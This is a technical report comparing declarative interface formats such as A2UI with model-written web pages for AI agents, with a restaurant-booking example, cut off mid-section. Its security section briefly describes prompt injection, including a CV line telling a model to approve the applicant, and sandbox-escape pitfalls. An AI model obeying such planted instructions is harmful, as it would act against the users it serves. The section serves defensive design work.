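# Declarative component specifications versus executable code for agent-generated interfaces

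## What it means for an agent to produce an interface

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and outputs. Agents began by answering in text, but many now also answer with forms, charts, maps and small tools that the user operates inside an application that is already open, called the host application. Developers call this generative UI (user interface) and build it in two main ways. The agent can send a declarative specification, which is data describing which components to show and how to arrange them. A component is a reusable element, such as a button, text field or card, that the host application already has the code to draw. Or the agent can send executable code, which the host application runs to produce the interface. Some systems mix the two.

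### A booking as text and as a form

Suppose a user asks an agent for a table on Friday at a restaurant called Lucia's. The restaurant takes a deposit of $40, so before the agent pays anything the user has to confirm the date, the party size and the deposit. In text, the agent might reply:

> Lucia's has a table on Friday 11 December at 7:30 pm. Is it still for two people? The restaurant takes a $40 deposit when you book. Shall I go ahead?

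If the user types "yes", all is well. "Yes, but make it three" is harder, because the agent now has to find out whether a table for three is free and whether the deposit has gone up, and then ask again. As a form, the same reply might contain:

| Field | Control | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Calendar of days with free tables | Friday 11 December, 7:30 pm |
| Party size | Number from 1 to 8 | 2 |
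| Deposit | Text the user cannot edit | $40 |
| Decision | Two buttons | "Confirm and pay $40", "Cancel" |

The field's usual example is booking a table. In the version in Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025), a user types four messages and still has no table, only a list of seven free times. *Developer's guide to Gemini Enterprise and A2UI integration* (Wang and Tian, 2026) adds two more situations that text handles badly: choosing among many options, which leaves the user copying from a long list, and presenting spatial information, which text reduces to an address. The guide also describes a benefit to the agent. When the user presses a button, the host application sends back structured data, so the agent receives an exact date and doesn't have to interpret "Friday".

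*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared model-generated interfaces with ordinary chat replies and found that the interfaces improved human preference by up to 72%. That figure is the best case among several kinds of task. Because the comparison was with chat, it gives no reason to prefer declarative specifications over executable code, or the reverse.

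### What the host application receives

Discussions of generative UI often conflate three questions: who writes the interface, whether they write it in advance or for a single request, and what the host application receives. The last question is the easiest to start with, and it requires some web vocabulary.

HTML is the text format for web pages, and its tags mark headings, fields and buttons. JavaScript is the programming language that browsers run to make a page respond to clicks or fetch new information. React is a widely used JavaScript library for building interfaces from components, each of which accepts certain named values. JSON is a notation for data, made of names, values and lists, and is not executed. A schema lists what a JSON message must contain and which values it may hold, and schema validation automatically checks a message against that list.

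For the booking, the host might receive no more than the name of a component and the values to put in it:

```json
{ "component": "BookingCard",
  "values": { "date": "2026-12-11", "partySize": 2, "deposit": 40 } }
```

This is the simplest design, and AI SDK's *Generative User Interfaces*, a guide to a JavaScript toolkit for AI applications, illustrates it with a weather card. The developers give the model a tool (a function it may call) and a schema for the tool's input. When the model calls the tool with a location, the function returns the weather, and a React component that the developers wrote displays it. In the restaurant example, the model would supply the restaurant, the day and the party size, and the function would look up the $40 deposit in the booking system, so the figure would not come from the model. The developers would also have chosen every label on the card. The drawback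 is that somebody has to build the booking card beforehand.

A component tree leaves more to the agent. It is a description in which components contain other components:

```json
{ "component": "Card", "children": [
  { "component": "Text", "text": "Lucia's, Friday 11 December, 7:30 pm" },
  { "component": "NumberField", "label": "Party size", "value": 2 },
  { "component": "Text", "text": "Deposit: $40" },
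  { "component": "Button", "label": "Confirm and pay", "action": "confirm" } ] }
```

Here the agent picks the parts, their order and the wording, and the host application's renderer turns that description into visible elements. The host usually also has a catalog, which lists the components and functions an agent can use and the properties each accepts. Validation against the catalog catches a component that does not exist or a party size of "two" where the schema requires a number. It would not catch a wrong amount in "Deposit: $4", because that is still valid text. Describing interfaces as data is older than today's agents. Microsoft's Adaptive Cards and Slack's Block Kit describe message cards in JSON, and companies have long sent screen layouts from a server to their mobile apps, a practice called server-driven UI.

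Or the host receives code. In this shortened example, the payment function is defined elsewhere on the page:

```html
<label>Party size <input id="n" type="number" value="2"></label>
<p>Deposit: $<span id="d">40</span></p>
<button onclick="pay()">Confirm and pay</button>
<script>
  n.oninput = () => { d.textContent = n.value * 20; };
</script>
```

The script recalculates the deposit at $20 a head as the user changes the party size. The host application's developers didn't have to foresee that behaviour or build a component for it. Lucia's may not charge $20 a head, however. If the model knew only that the deposit for two was $40, it would have had to guess the rate for other party sizes.

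Another design sends the host less than a component tree. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, which run on tool servers. Under MCP's *Elicitation* (2026), a server that needs information from the user sends a schema describing it, and the host application decides how to ask. The schema is a flat list of text, numbers, yes-or-no values and choices; the designers deliberately left out nested structures to keep things simple for the host. The user can accept, decline or cancel, and the host must show which server sent the request. Such a form could collect the date, the party size and a yes or no to the deposit, but not the card number, because servers must not use these forms to request passwords or payment credentials. For those, the server has to send the user to a web address outside the exchange.

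### Who writes it, and when

An interface may come from a model, from the developers of a remote agent or tool server (one that another organisation runs), or from the developers of the host application, and often more than one of them contributes. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* orders interfaces on a single scale from control to flexibility: "static" interfaces, in which the agent selects a hand-built component; "declarative" ones, in which it returns a structured description; and "open-ended" ones, in which it writes raw code. *The State of Agentic UI* (Barkai and Tarbert, 2025) uses nearly the same groups.

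The line is a useful summary as long as a model writes everything that the host's developers did not. That assumption fails for MCP Apps, which are interfaces that a tool server supplies as web pages. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes these pages as templates that the server declares beforehand, so that a host can review the HTML before showing it. The host runs code that its developers did not write, but a model may not have written any of it during the conversation either. By contrast, an agent may compose a new component tree during the conversation, or it may fill in a template that its developers prepared in advance.

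Three designs differ on these questions. A2UI limits agents to components the application has approved. In UI4A, a model writes ordinary interface code and can draw on a curated set of components. Google Research's system writes a web page for each answer. The three compare as follows.

| Design | Who writes the interface | When | What the host receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call that fills a card | Host's developers | In advance | Component name and values |
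| MCP elicitation | Tool server sets the questions, host draws the form | Either | Schema of the answers wanted |
| A2UI | Usually a model, using the host's components | For this request, or from a template | Component tree and data |
| UI4A | A model, with ready-made components available | For this request | Code |
| MCP App | Tool server's developers | Typically in advance | Web page with code |
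| Google Research's system | A model | For this request | Web page with code |

An interface's authorship and its format raise different concerns. No person has tested a booking page that a model wrote a few seconds ago. The restaurant's own developers have probably tested a page they wrote last year well, but the user still has to wonder whether those developers are honest.

### Attacks on the page and attacks on the model

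Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. For example, Medley and West write in *Content security policy* that only code from a bank's own address should have access to the bank's data. In cross-site scripting, an attacker bypasses this policy by getting a site to deliver hostile code along with its own content. The browser runs that code with the site's privileges because it cannot tell the two apart. A host application that pasted an agent's HTML into its own page would be open to the same attack, and a script inside the booking form could read whatever the rest of the page can read.

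The usual precaution is a sandboxed iframe, which is a web page embedded in another page and restricted by the browser. According to WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the HTML standard, the browser by default treats the embedded page as having its own origin, unrelated to any other site, and disables its scripts and forms. Developers then re-enable individual abilities. An interactive booking page needs its scripts, so the host will normally allow them. If the host also lets the page keep its real origin, and that origin is the same as the host's, the page can remove the sandbox attribute, reload itself and escape the restrictions.

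A sandbox does not settle which servers a page may contact. That is the job of a content security policy, a set of rules that the browser enforces about which scripts a page may run and where it may connect. A policy for the booking page might permit connections to the restaurant's server and nowhere else. The details are easy to get wrong. Medley and West note that the rule for where forms may submit does not inherit the policy's default, so a developer who blocks everything by default and forgets that rule has left form submission open to any address. (The sandbox would still block it, unless the host had switched forms back on.)

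In a prompt injection attack, the attacker targets the model rather than the browser, by putting instructions for the model to follow in text it will read, such as a web page or a restaurant's listing. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. He contrasts this with cross-site scripting, where engineers can enforce a separation between data and instructions. A language model has no such separation, since all of its input is text from which it predicts more text. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent the attack, and he advises limiting what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

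Whether prompt injection can lead to code injection depends on what the model is allowed to produce. If the model writes code, an injected instruction can make it write hostile code, and the sandbox and content security policy have to contain the damage. If the model can only fill in approved components, an injected instruction can't introduce a script, assuming the renderer doesn't interpret text as code, but it can still change the words the interface displays.

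### What to compare

This report compares the designs on five criteria. The first is expressiveness, the range of interfaces an agent can produce. If a user wants to pick a table from a floor plan, a fixed booking card cannot show the plan, a catalog can if somebody has added a floor-plan component, and free code can if the model can write the code for it.

Consistency covers how well the interface matches the rest of the host application in looks and behaviour, and whether the same request produces much the same form at different times. The A2UI project's own comparison emphasises the match with the host application. The host controls the styling of a component tree, while the remote server controls the styling of an MCP App. Some businesses will prefer to have their own server control the styling, since a restaurant, for example, may want its own colours rather than the assistant's.

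Reliability is how often the interface appears and works when the user operates its controls. It should be considered together with waiting time and the money spent on the model's output, because more time or money can often improve it. A longer program takes a model longer to write, and a user who only wants to confirm a booking will not wait long.

Injection risk is the chance that hostile material, whether from a listing the agent read or from a remote agent, will run code or trigger an action that the user did not ask for, together with the resulting harm. Trust in the author is a separate matter of whether the user can rely on the interface to state accurately what it will do. A card can show "$40" above a button that pays $400, even if every component comes from the approved catalog and the JSON is valid. A model's mistake could cause this without any attacker.

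Engineers take opposite approaches to these criteria, and one is to restrict what the model can produce. *Portal UX Agent* (2025) describes "bounded generation", which turns a user's request in ordinary language into a composition of vetted components that software can check against a schema. Google's engineers similarly reason that running whatever code a model produces may be a serious security risk, and they wanted a format "safe like data, but expressive like code". They also argue that a flat list of components is easy for a model to generate piece by piece.

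The opposing view is that a catalog limits what an agent can produce. *Generative UI* (2026), which describes the Google Research system, envisions a custom experience for any prompt, including the many requests for which no company would ever pay a designer. *Macaron-V1* (2026), which introduces UI4A, grants that catalog-based interfaces are easier to verify and audit but calls them "capped by the catalog". It also argues that ordinary interface code is easier for models because they already know how to write it, whereas they would have to learn a special format. A host's developers can add components to the catalog, but *ABRA* (2026) observes that richer interactions in such systems often need new components or new application logic. Somebody would have to build the floor plan at Lucia's before the user asks for it.

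## A2UI, which limits agents to components the application has approved

A2UI (Agent to UI) is the main open format for component trees. Google started the project, and outside contributors include CopilotKit, a company whose software connects agents to applications.

### From version 0.8 to version 1.0

The version 0.8 specification from September 2025 (A2UI, 2025) calls for a language model to stream an abstract description of an interface and for the user's device to draw it piece by piece with native controls. Google had been building A2UI for some of its own products and made it public on 15 December 2025.

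An agent inside an application can change the screen directly, but one on another organisation's server has to send something for the application to display. Developers had traditionally sent HTML or JavaScript and confined it to a sandboxed iframe. Google argued that this approach is heavy, often looks out of place, and complicates security boundaries. A declarative description also helps when several agents work together, because the coordinating agent can read a short A2UI message more easily than a finished web page.

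A well-configured sandbox also protects the host from hostile code, so A2UI's advantages over sandboxed code are in appearance and portability. A date field described in A2UI becomes the phone's own date field, with the host's styling and accessibility features, and an iPhone app or a web page can display the same message. Google acknowledges that the host gains control over styling "at the expense of the agent".

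Version 0.9, released in 2026, changed how models write the format. Version 0.8 had relied on structured output, which holds a model to a strict JSON schema, but CopilotKit's *A2UI v0.9* reports that models kept failing on complex nested structures. In version 0.9, developers put the schema and some examples in the model's instructions, let it write freely and check the result afterwards. Any errors are sent back to the model, which tries again before anything reaches the user. A bad first attempt therefore requires another call to the model. InfoQ's *Google Releases A2UI v0.9* (2026) describes the release's main idea as having agents use an application's existing design system instead of inventing components.

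Motwani (2026) announced the first stable version of A2UI on 11 November 2026 in *A2UI 1.0*. Atlassian is adding A2UI to Jira, its project-tracking software, so that an agent missing a detail can ask for it with an interactive card inside the work item. The data company Alation uses A2UI to build its feeds. Other software will take a while to move to 1.0. Google's renderer for Android still supported only 0.9.1 at the release, and 凤凰网's *谷歌AI新协议正式发布，字节跳动已提前布局* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini Enterprise was also on 0.9.1 and ByteDance's Lynx framework was on 0.9.

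### Agreeing on a catalog

An agent needs information about which components the host can draw before it can describe an interface. Under A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), the renderer lists the component catalogs it supports, and the agent lists those it can write for. Both send their lists in the metadata of whatever connection they use.

The lists contain only catalog names. These usually look like web addresses, but nothing has to exist at those addresses, so the developers on both sides must already have the same catalog. The renderer can instead send a complete catalog with its request, but agents reject these "inline" catalogs unless their developers have chosen to accept them.

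Besides components and functions, a catalog can include written advice for the model and, since version 1.0, nesting rules, such as one that allows a menu item only inside a menu. The project supplies a basic catalog of 18 components, including text, images, rows, columns, cards, tabs, text fields, sliders, choice pickers and date inputs. This catalog is optional, and the project expects most finished applications to define their own.

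According to A2UI's *v1.0 Evolution Guide*, version 1.0 also removed the theme setting, which let an agent specify a primary colour. That setting was the agent's only control over branding. A new surface that still includes a theme now fails strict validation.

### The booking form as a message

Here is a version 1.0 message for the table at Lucia's. It assumes that the components and functions in the host's catalog, `urn:example:assistant`, were copied from the basic catalog. It leaves out the Cancel button to keep the example short.

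```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "lucias_booking",
    "catalogId": "urn:example:assistant",
    "components": [
      { "id": "root", "component": "Column",
        "children": ["title", "when", "party", "deposit", "confirm"] },
      { "id": "title", "component": "Text", "text": "## Lucia's" },
      { "id": "when", "component": "DateTimeInput",
        "label": "Date and time", "enableDate": true, "enableTime": true,
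        "value": { "@path": "/booking/when" } },
      { "id": "party", "component": "Slider", "label": "Party size",
        "min": 1, "max": 8, "steps": 7,
        "value": { "@path": "/booking/partySize" } },
      { "id": "deposit", "component": "Text",
        "text": { "@path": "/booking/deposit" } },
      { "id": "confirm_label", "component": "Text",
        "text": "Confirm and pay" },
      { "id": "confirm", "component": "Button", "child": "confirm_label",
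        "action": { "event": { "name": "confirm_booking", "context": {
          "when": { "@path": "/booking/when" },
          "partySize": { "@path": "/booking/partySize" } } } },
        "@checks": [ { "condition": { "@call": "required",
          "args": { "value": { "@path": "/booking/when" } } },
          "message": "Choose a date and time." } ] }
    ],
    "dataModel": { "booking": {
      "when": "2026-12-11T19:30:00",
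      "partySize": 2,
      "deposit": "Deposit: $40" } }
  }
}
```

A surface is an area of the screen that the agent can fill, and `createSurface` opens one. Before version 1.0, the agent had to send the components and the data afterwards in separate messages, which is now optional.

The components form a flat list. The column lists the slider's ID, `party`, among its children, whereas the card in the earlier example contained its fields directly. The data model at the bottom stores the values separately, and each `@path` is a data binding to one of them. The entry under `@checks` disables the button while the date is empty.

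First, software checks the message against the schema and the catalog. The agent's side can do this before sending, so the model can correct any mistakes. If the model had written `"max": "eight"`, the error would include the code `VALIDATION_FAILED`, the location of the faulty field and a sentence describing the mistake. The check can also find a child ID that matches no component, because catalogs must mark which properties hold IDs.

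Next, the renderer loads the data, stores the components by ID and starts drawing from `root`. It looks up each child in turn and draws the matching native control, so an iPhone user gets Apple's date picker and a web user gets the browser's. The `##` in the title is Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and makes the title a heading.

### Why the list is flat

Each component in a flat list is complete on its own, whereas a card in a nested description isn't complete until the model has written everything inside it and closed the brackets in the right order. The agent can send a column before its children, and the renderer draws placeholders until they arrive. Components can come in any order, but nothing appears until the root arrives.

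Putting everything into one `createSurface` message, as above, gives up some of that benefit. The renderer handles each message as a unit, so the user sees nothing until the whole form has arrived. The delay hardly matters for seven components, but for a long page the agent would do better to create an empty surface and then send the components in several `updateComponents` messages.

The agent uses the same type of message for later changes. To add a line about the terrace, it sends a new text component and a new version of the column that includes the new component's ID in its list of children. The slider and the button stay as they are.

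Flat lists are harder to check than nested objects. An ordinary JSON schema can restrict what appears inside a nested object, but it can't follow an ID to another item in a list and check that component's type. Version 1.0 therefore needed separate nesting rules, which the renderer applies after assembling the tree.

Keeping the data separate from the components also lets the agent describe a repeated element only once. If Lucia's had seven free times, the agent could describe one row and bind a list to the seven values, and the renderer would make a copy of the row for each. When one of the times is no longer free, only the data has to change.

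### The user's answer

Suppose the user drags the slider to 3. The renderer immediately writes 3 into its local copy of the data, and anything else bound to that value changes too. When the user presses the button, the renderer looks up the values named in the button's `context` and sends them to the agent:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "action": {
    "name": "confirm_booking",
    "surfaceId": "lucias_booking",
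    "sourceComponentId": "confirm",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z",
    "context": { "when": "2026-12-11T19:30:00", "partySize": 3 }
  }
}
```

By default, the agent receives only the values its button specifies. If the agent sets `sendDataModel` when it opens the surface, the renderer attaches the surface's entire data model to every message it sends to that agent. Other agents don't receive the data model.

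This form has a fault, though. The deposit line still reads $40 when the slider reads 3, because nothing connects the two. If a table for three needs $60, the agent only finds out about the change after the user has pressed "Confirm and pay". It then has to correct the figure with an `updateDataModel` message and ask again:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "updateDataModel": {
    "surfaceId": "lucias_booking",
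    "path": "/booking/deposit",
    "value": "Deposit: $60"
  }
}
```

After the booking, `deleteSurface` removes the form and its data. The renderer treats a second `createSurface` with the same ID as an error while the first surface exists.

### Functions in both directions

The form can't work out the new deposit by itself. The basic catalog has no arithmetic, and its advice to the model states that A2UI doesn't support operators such as `+`. The JavaScript version of this form multiplied the party size by $20, which was a guess. In A2UI, the agent can bind the deposit line to a function instead:

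```json
{ "id": "deposit", "component": "Text",
  "text": { "@call": "depositText",
    "args": { "partySize": { "@path": "/booking/partySize" } } } }
```

If the renderer has no `depositText` function, it sends the call to the agent in a `callAgentFunction` message, with the party size already filled in. The agent can look up the deposit in the restaurant's booking system and return the text. Meanwhile, the renderer shows the old value or a loading indicator. The same mechanism could check whether a table is free, and Motwani gives a reservation picker as an example use.

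If a function call that supplies a displayed value fails, the value becomes null and the rest of the form, including the button, keeps working. If a function call that is part of a check fails, the check counts as not passed and the button stays disabled. For a deposit, the developer would want both the displayed value and the check.

Calls can also go the other way. With `callRendererFunction`, the agent asks the host to run one of the host's own functions, such as one that reports the screen's resolution, and the renderer must send back a result or an error. This could be dangerous if the agent could call anything, so the catalog gives each function an `allowedCallers` setting:

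| Setting | The interface can use it | The agent can call it directly |
|---|---|---|
| `rendererOnly` (the default) | Yes | No |
| `agentOnly` | No | Yes |
| `rendererOrAgent` | Yes | Yes |

A second setting, `requiresUserActivation`, lets a function run only when the user has just done something, such as pressing a button. The basic catalog uses it for `openUrl`, which opens a web page. An agent can put a link behind a button, but it can't open the page itself, even by binding the function to text that the renderer evaluates as it draws. Any function with this setting must also be `rendererOnly`.

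The renderer reads both settings from its catalog when a call arrives. Version 1.0 removed the caller setting from the function-call message, so the agent has no field for claiming a permission. The renderer also checks functions nested in another call's arguments, because an agent could otherwise hide a forbidden function inside a permitted one.

### Components and functions the host does not have

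If the agent asks for a component called `FloorPlan` and the host hasn't registered one, the message fails validation. The software determines what the user sees next. *Generative UI (A2UI)*, a guide to Genkit, Google's toolkit for building AI applications, describes three settings. By default, Genkit drops the faulty block and logs it. Developers can instead have it fail the agent's whole turn or skip the check. Even with the check off, the host cannot draw a floor plan because it has no code for one.

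Under A2UI's rules for agent-to-agent connections, the renderer applies each message completely or not at all, then moves on to the next one. One unknown component can therefore keep a whole form from appearing, so it is safer for an agent to send unusual components separately from the parts the user needs.

The renderer treats unknown functions more leniently, unless the agent calls one directly with `callRendererFunction`, which the renderer must refuse. If an unknown function appears inside a component, the renderer treats it as belonging to the agent and sends the call there, as it did with `depositText`. An agent that doesn't recognise the name returns an error. Hosts can be stricter and reject functions missing from their catalogs, but then their developers must declare every agent-side function in advance.

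This leniency doesn't let foreign code onto the user's device, but it does affect what data leaves the device. According to the specification, typing in a field doesn't trigger a request to the agent, which receives the values only when the user acts. But if a displayed value or a check depends on an agent-side function, the renderer sends the function's arguments whenever they change. The restaurant's agent would then learn that the user had tried a party of five, even if the user went back to two and cancelled. This is harmless for a party size, but a host that handles medical or financial forms has good reason to choose the stricter behaviour.

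### How much of this is still data

By version 1.0, A2UI has features that blur the contrast its supporters draw between data and code, though the contrast is still clear for a plain form. An agent can write text containing expressions, such as `Table for ${/booking/partySize}`, and the expressions can call functions whose arguments contain further calls. It can also combine conditions with `and`, `or` and `not`, and repeat a component over a list. All of this recalculates when the data changes.

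An A2UI message is comparable to a spreadsheet formula, which can perform elaborate computations but only with functions the spreadsheet program already has. The message can call only functions that the host has built or that run on the agent's own server, and it cannot define new ones.

Even so, A2UI needs safety rules that a format made only of labels and values would not, because it evaluates expressions from untrusted sources. The basic catalog has a function that tests text against a regular expression, which is a pattern such as "ten digits". Certain patterns make a matching program try so many combinations that it effectively hangs. Version 1.0 therefore bans several constructions and limits patterns to 256 characters and the text being matched to 4,096.

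The catalog limits what an agent can do more than the use of JSON does. If a host registered a function called `runScript` that executed any text it received, agents could send code through A2UI in valid messages. With a modest catalog, the agent can do very little on the device, but its own server can still compute anything and send back the results. Each result requires a trip over the network, which is fast enough for looking up a deposit but too slow for a drawing that has to follow the user's finger.

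### Shorter notation and values the model never sees

The booking message is long for what it does, so the project has added quicker and cheaper ways to produce it. A2UI Express is a compact notation that software on the server turns into ordinary A2UI messages. Part of the booking form would look like this:

```text
surface("lucias_booking")
root = Column([party, confirm])
party = Slider("Party size", 1, 8, $/booking/partySize, 7)
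confirm = Button(Text("Confirm and pay"), "primary",
  Event("confirm_booking", {partySize: $/booking/partySize}))
```

According to Genkit, Express uses far fewer tokens than the equivalent JSON. It does this by omitting property names, so each value's position determines its meaning. This makes some mistakes easier to make. For example, a model that swapped the 1 and the 8 would reverse the slider's limits, but both values would still be valid numbers.

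Genkit describes a more common error, in which the model writes a label where a component belongs, as in `Button("Refresh")` instead of `Button(Text("Refresh"))`. When the block fails to compile, Genkit's version for the Dart programming language asks the model once to repair it, with a limit of 30 seconds for all repairs combined. A repaired form appears at the end of the answer, wherever the model originally put it. If the repair fails, Genkit drops the form by default.

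Macros, currently available in the Python toolkit, go further by adding what Motwani calls "programmatic component expansion and data binding". For example, a model might specify a booking card with a reservation number, and ordinary code on the server would expand that into the column, slider and button and fill in the deposit from the booking system. Motwani also mentions models that choose components directly instead of writing text.

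Filling in data on the server, like the tool call behind the booking card, keeps the model from getting the deposit wrong. Motwani presents this mainly as a privacy feature because sensitive values "never reach the model", which is true of values the server sends to the screen. But when a user presses a button, Genkit by default turns the press into a line of text for the model, including the values in the button's context. A developer who wants to keep a typed account number from the model has to handle it before that step.

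Server-side binding also protects only the values developers route through it. Unless the catalog forbids free text, the model can still write "Deposit: $4" in an ordinary text component next to the correct figure.

### What nobody has built

The form above lacks the calendar first imagined for Lucia's, which showed only days with free tables. The date input in the basic catalog accepts an earliest and a latest date, but has no property for excluding full days in between. The agent could instead offer the free times in a choice picker or check each date after the user picks it.

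The floor plan is a harder case. An agent limited to the basic catalog could show a picture of the dining room and list the table numbers underneath. The user could choose table 12 from the list, but couldn't tap it on the picture. *Macaron-V1* and *ABRA* both object to catalogs on these grounds, and they are right about any particular catalog.

The usual reply is that the host can add the missing component. Registering one is easy. Genkit's example, a `MetricCard`, needs a name, a short description for the model and a list of properties. A developer could register a `FloorPlan` that takes the tables' positions and reports which one the user tapped, and it would work for every restaurant. A chart or map component covers an even wider range of requests. A few dozen such components probably cover most of what people ask of a booking or shopping assistant, so the objection is much weaker for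 those tasks.

Registering the component is only a small part of the work. Someone also has to write the floor plan for each platform the host supports, make it usable with a screen reader and keep its description accurate enough for a model to use. In Google Cloud's published component list for Gemini Enterprise, for example, the expansion panel, a box that opens and closes, has separate documented properties for its title, description, state and screen-reader label. New versions of the format add more work because catalogs written for 0.9 don't run directly on 1.0. Genkit's bundled 0.9 catalog has only 12 components and no date input, so the booking form would need a different design for any user whose app hadn't been upgraded.

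Custom components also make A2UI messages less portable, which weakens one of its main selling points. Google promises that the same message will work in many applications, but this requires the applications to share a catalog. If one assistant has a floor-plan component and another doesn't, the restaurant's agent needs a different form for each. Inline catalogs help because a host can describe its floor-plan component to an agent that has never seen one, but the agent's model then has to use an unfamiliar component correctly on the first try.

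A host can avoid most of this work by registering a component that displays a web page. A2UI's project page suggests that hosts wrap existing components, including sandboxed iframes, and decide how far to trust each one. The agent's choices remain as limited as before if the iframe shows only pages that the host's developers wrote. But if the iframe accepts HTML from the agent, the catalog no longer limits what the agent can show, and the host depends on the sandbox and content security policy that A2UI was meant to make unnecessary.

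## Google Research's system that writes a web page for each answer

In Google Research's system, a Gemini model writes a complete web page for each prompt without using a catalog. The user's browser shows that page as the answer.

### From prompt to page

The system in *Generative UI* has three parts: a long set of instructions for the model, a server that provides search and images, and some small programs that repair the page afterwards. An early version of the instructions, about 3,000 words long, requires the model to build an interactive application even where a sentence would do, so a user who asks for the time should get a working clock. The model must take facts about people, places and events from a search, and it must leave out any button that would need a server that doesn't exist.

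Before writing anything, the model follows a fixed sequence: it interprets the request, chooses an application, plans the content, runs its searches, generates about a dozen feature ideas and discards the weak ones. It then writes a single file containing the HTML, CSS and JavaScript. Markers at the start and end of the file let software extract it from the model's reply.

Facts from a search go back to the model, but pictures go straight to the browser. The model writes an address such as `/image?query=Lucias+dining+room` into the page, and the browser fetches the picture from the server when the page loads. An address beginning with `/gen` makes the server generate a new picture instead. Bypassing the model saves time, but the model never receives the picture, so it can't check whether a photograph shows the right restaurant.

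Nine small programs, called post-processors, then edit the page. One inserts the real access key for services such as Google Maps, and another adds a script that reports errors from the user's browser. The other seven repair mistakes the model tends to make, such as using icons that don't exist or putting source citations in the middle of its JavaScript. An A2UI renderer can check a whole message against a schema that defines what is allowed, but a free-form page has no such schema, so these repairs cover only common mistakes. None of the nine programs tests the page's buttons.

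If the user asks for a change, the model regenerates the whole page, whereas an A2UI agent can replace one component. The instructions also forbid code that accesses the surrounding page, but only a sandbox can enforce that rule. A later section uses a hostile restaurant listing as an example of how this kind of design handles malicious content.

### A fern that grows on the page

One prompt in the paper asked for an in-depth explanation of fractals, which are shapes that repeat their own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The resulting page included a "Chaos Game", a simulation that grows a fern out of dots. The program keeps track of one point. It picks one of four formulas at random, moves the point to wherever the formula puts it, draws a dot there and repeats. With the standard numbers for this fern, the core of such a program is short:

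```js
let x = 0, y = 0;
function grow() {
  for (let i = 0; i < 500; i++) {
    const r = Math.random();
    [x, y] = r < 0.01 ? [0, 0.16 * y]
      : r < 0.86 ? [0.85 * x + 0.04 * y, -0.04 * x + 0.85 * y + 1.6]
      : r < 0.93 ? [0.20 * x - 0.26 * y, 0.23 * x + 0.22 * y + 1.6]
      : [-0.15 * x + 0.28 * y, 0.26 * x + 0.24 * y + 0.44];
    pen.fillRect(300 + 50 * x, 600 - 55 * y, 1, 1);
  }
  requestAnimationFrame(grow);
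}
grow();
```

Here `pen` draws on a blank area of the page that other code sets up. The program adds 500 dots each time the screen refreshes, or about 30,000 a second on an ordinary display, so the fern takes shape while the user watches.

An agent limited to A2UI's basic catalog can't describe this demonstration, because the catalog has no component for drawing the dots, even if the agent's server calculated them. The agent could send a finished picture of a fern, but the user wouldn't see the shape emerge from random steps, which is the point of the demonstration.

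The host's developers could add a component for the fern, but it wouldn't cover the rest of the page, which includes a map of one fractal on which moving the mouse redraws a second. The next user may ask about ants, for which the instructions suggest a simulated colony with sliders for the number of ants. A component general enough for all of these would have to accept a program, so the host would again be running the agent's code. Unrestricted code isn't needed to book a table. It is most useful for teaching and exploration, the subjects of most of the paper's examples.

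### What the raters preferred

For comparison, the researchers hired 18 freelance web developers to make pages for the same prompts, and released the pages as a dataset called PAGEN. The developers charged $100 to $130 a page, spent about three to five hours on each, and could use AI tools. Their brief had much the same requirements as the model's instructions, including interactivity and no "walls of text". The "human expert" in the results is therefore a freelancer working for a few hours, which is a lower standard than a company's design team.

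The researchers used two sets of prompts. They drew 100 at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and removed eight that were potentially nonsensical or sensitive. They wrote another 100 themselves, mostly requests for information. Two raters judged each pair of answers, choosing the left one, the right one or neither, so each comparison has roughly 180 to 200 judgements. The percentages below exclude judgements where the rater chose neither.

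| Generated page compared with | LMArena prompts: page preferred | LMArena prompts: other preferred | Researchers' prompts: page preferred | Researchers' prompts: other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer's page | 35.3% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 55.5% |
| Formatted chat reply (markdown) | 82.8% | 13.9% | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Top Google search result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 73.5% | 19.0% |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 3.5% |

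The paper's claim that its pages are at least comparable to expert work half the time is based on the neutral answers as well as the 35.3%. The LMArena column is the better guide to ordinary use because the researchers' own set includes requests, such as "maze generator and solver", that a chat reply can hardly satisfy.

Older models often failed at this. On the LMArena prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had output errors in 60% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 29%, while the three newer models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3, had none. Even the older models almost never failed on the researchers' prompts, so the error rate depends heavily on the request. The zero rates also slightly understate the problem, since the paper lists occasional JavaScript, CSS and HTML errors among the system's limitations.

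Pages made with the full instructions scored only modestly higher than pages made with a minimal prompt, 1553 to 1496 on the Elo scale, which converts pairwise wins into ratings. With that gap, the full-instruction pages would be expected to win about 58 of 100 comparisons. When the researchers removed the core philosophy and its examples from the full instructions, the score fell to 1451, below the minimal prompt's.

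### The wait that raters did not have

The system often takes a minute or two to write a page. Showing the page as it is written roughly halves the time before the user can start using it. The raters did not have to wait, because the researchers left generation time out of the comparison and showed them stored pages.

This removes the page's main disadvantage, the wait, from the comparison. The 82.8% figure shows that people prefer the finished page to the finished chat reply, but not that they would choose to wait for it. The paper doesn't measure how the preference changes with delay. One of the researchers' own prompts was "is 897 prime?" A chat reply can answer that, or confirm a table at Lucia's, before the page has any content. A minute's wait matters much less for an explanation of fractals that someone will explore for half an hour.

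*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from a live product that generates interface designs. In the product's ordinary version, 52% of tasks finished within a minute and 9% took more than three minutes. After the product switched to a newer, faster model partway through the study, the share of tasks finishing within a minute rose from 47% to 53%, but the share taking more than three minutes also rose, from 6% to 10%. Traffic changed over the same period, so the model may not be the cause. Users of a design tool expect to wait longer than users of a chatbot, and one task can produce several screens.

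### A plan before the code

Chen and colleagues' system takes even longer to write each page. It uses Claude 3.7 to turn the user's question into a list of requirements, then a structured plan, and finally HTML, CSS and JavaScript.

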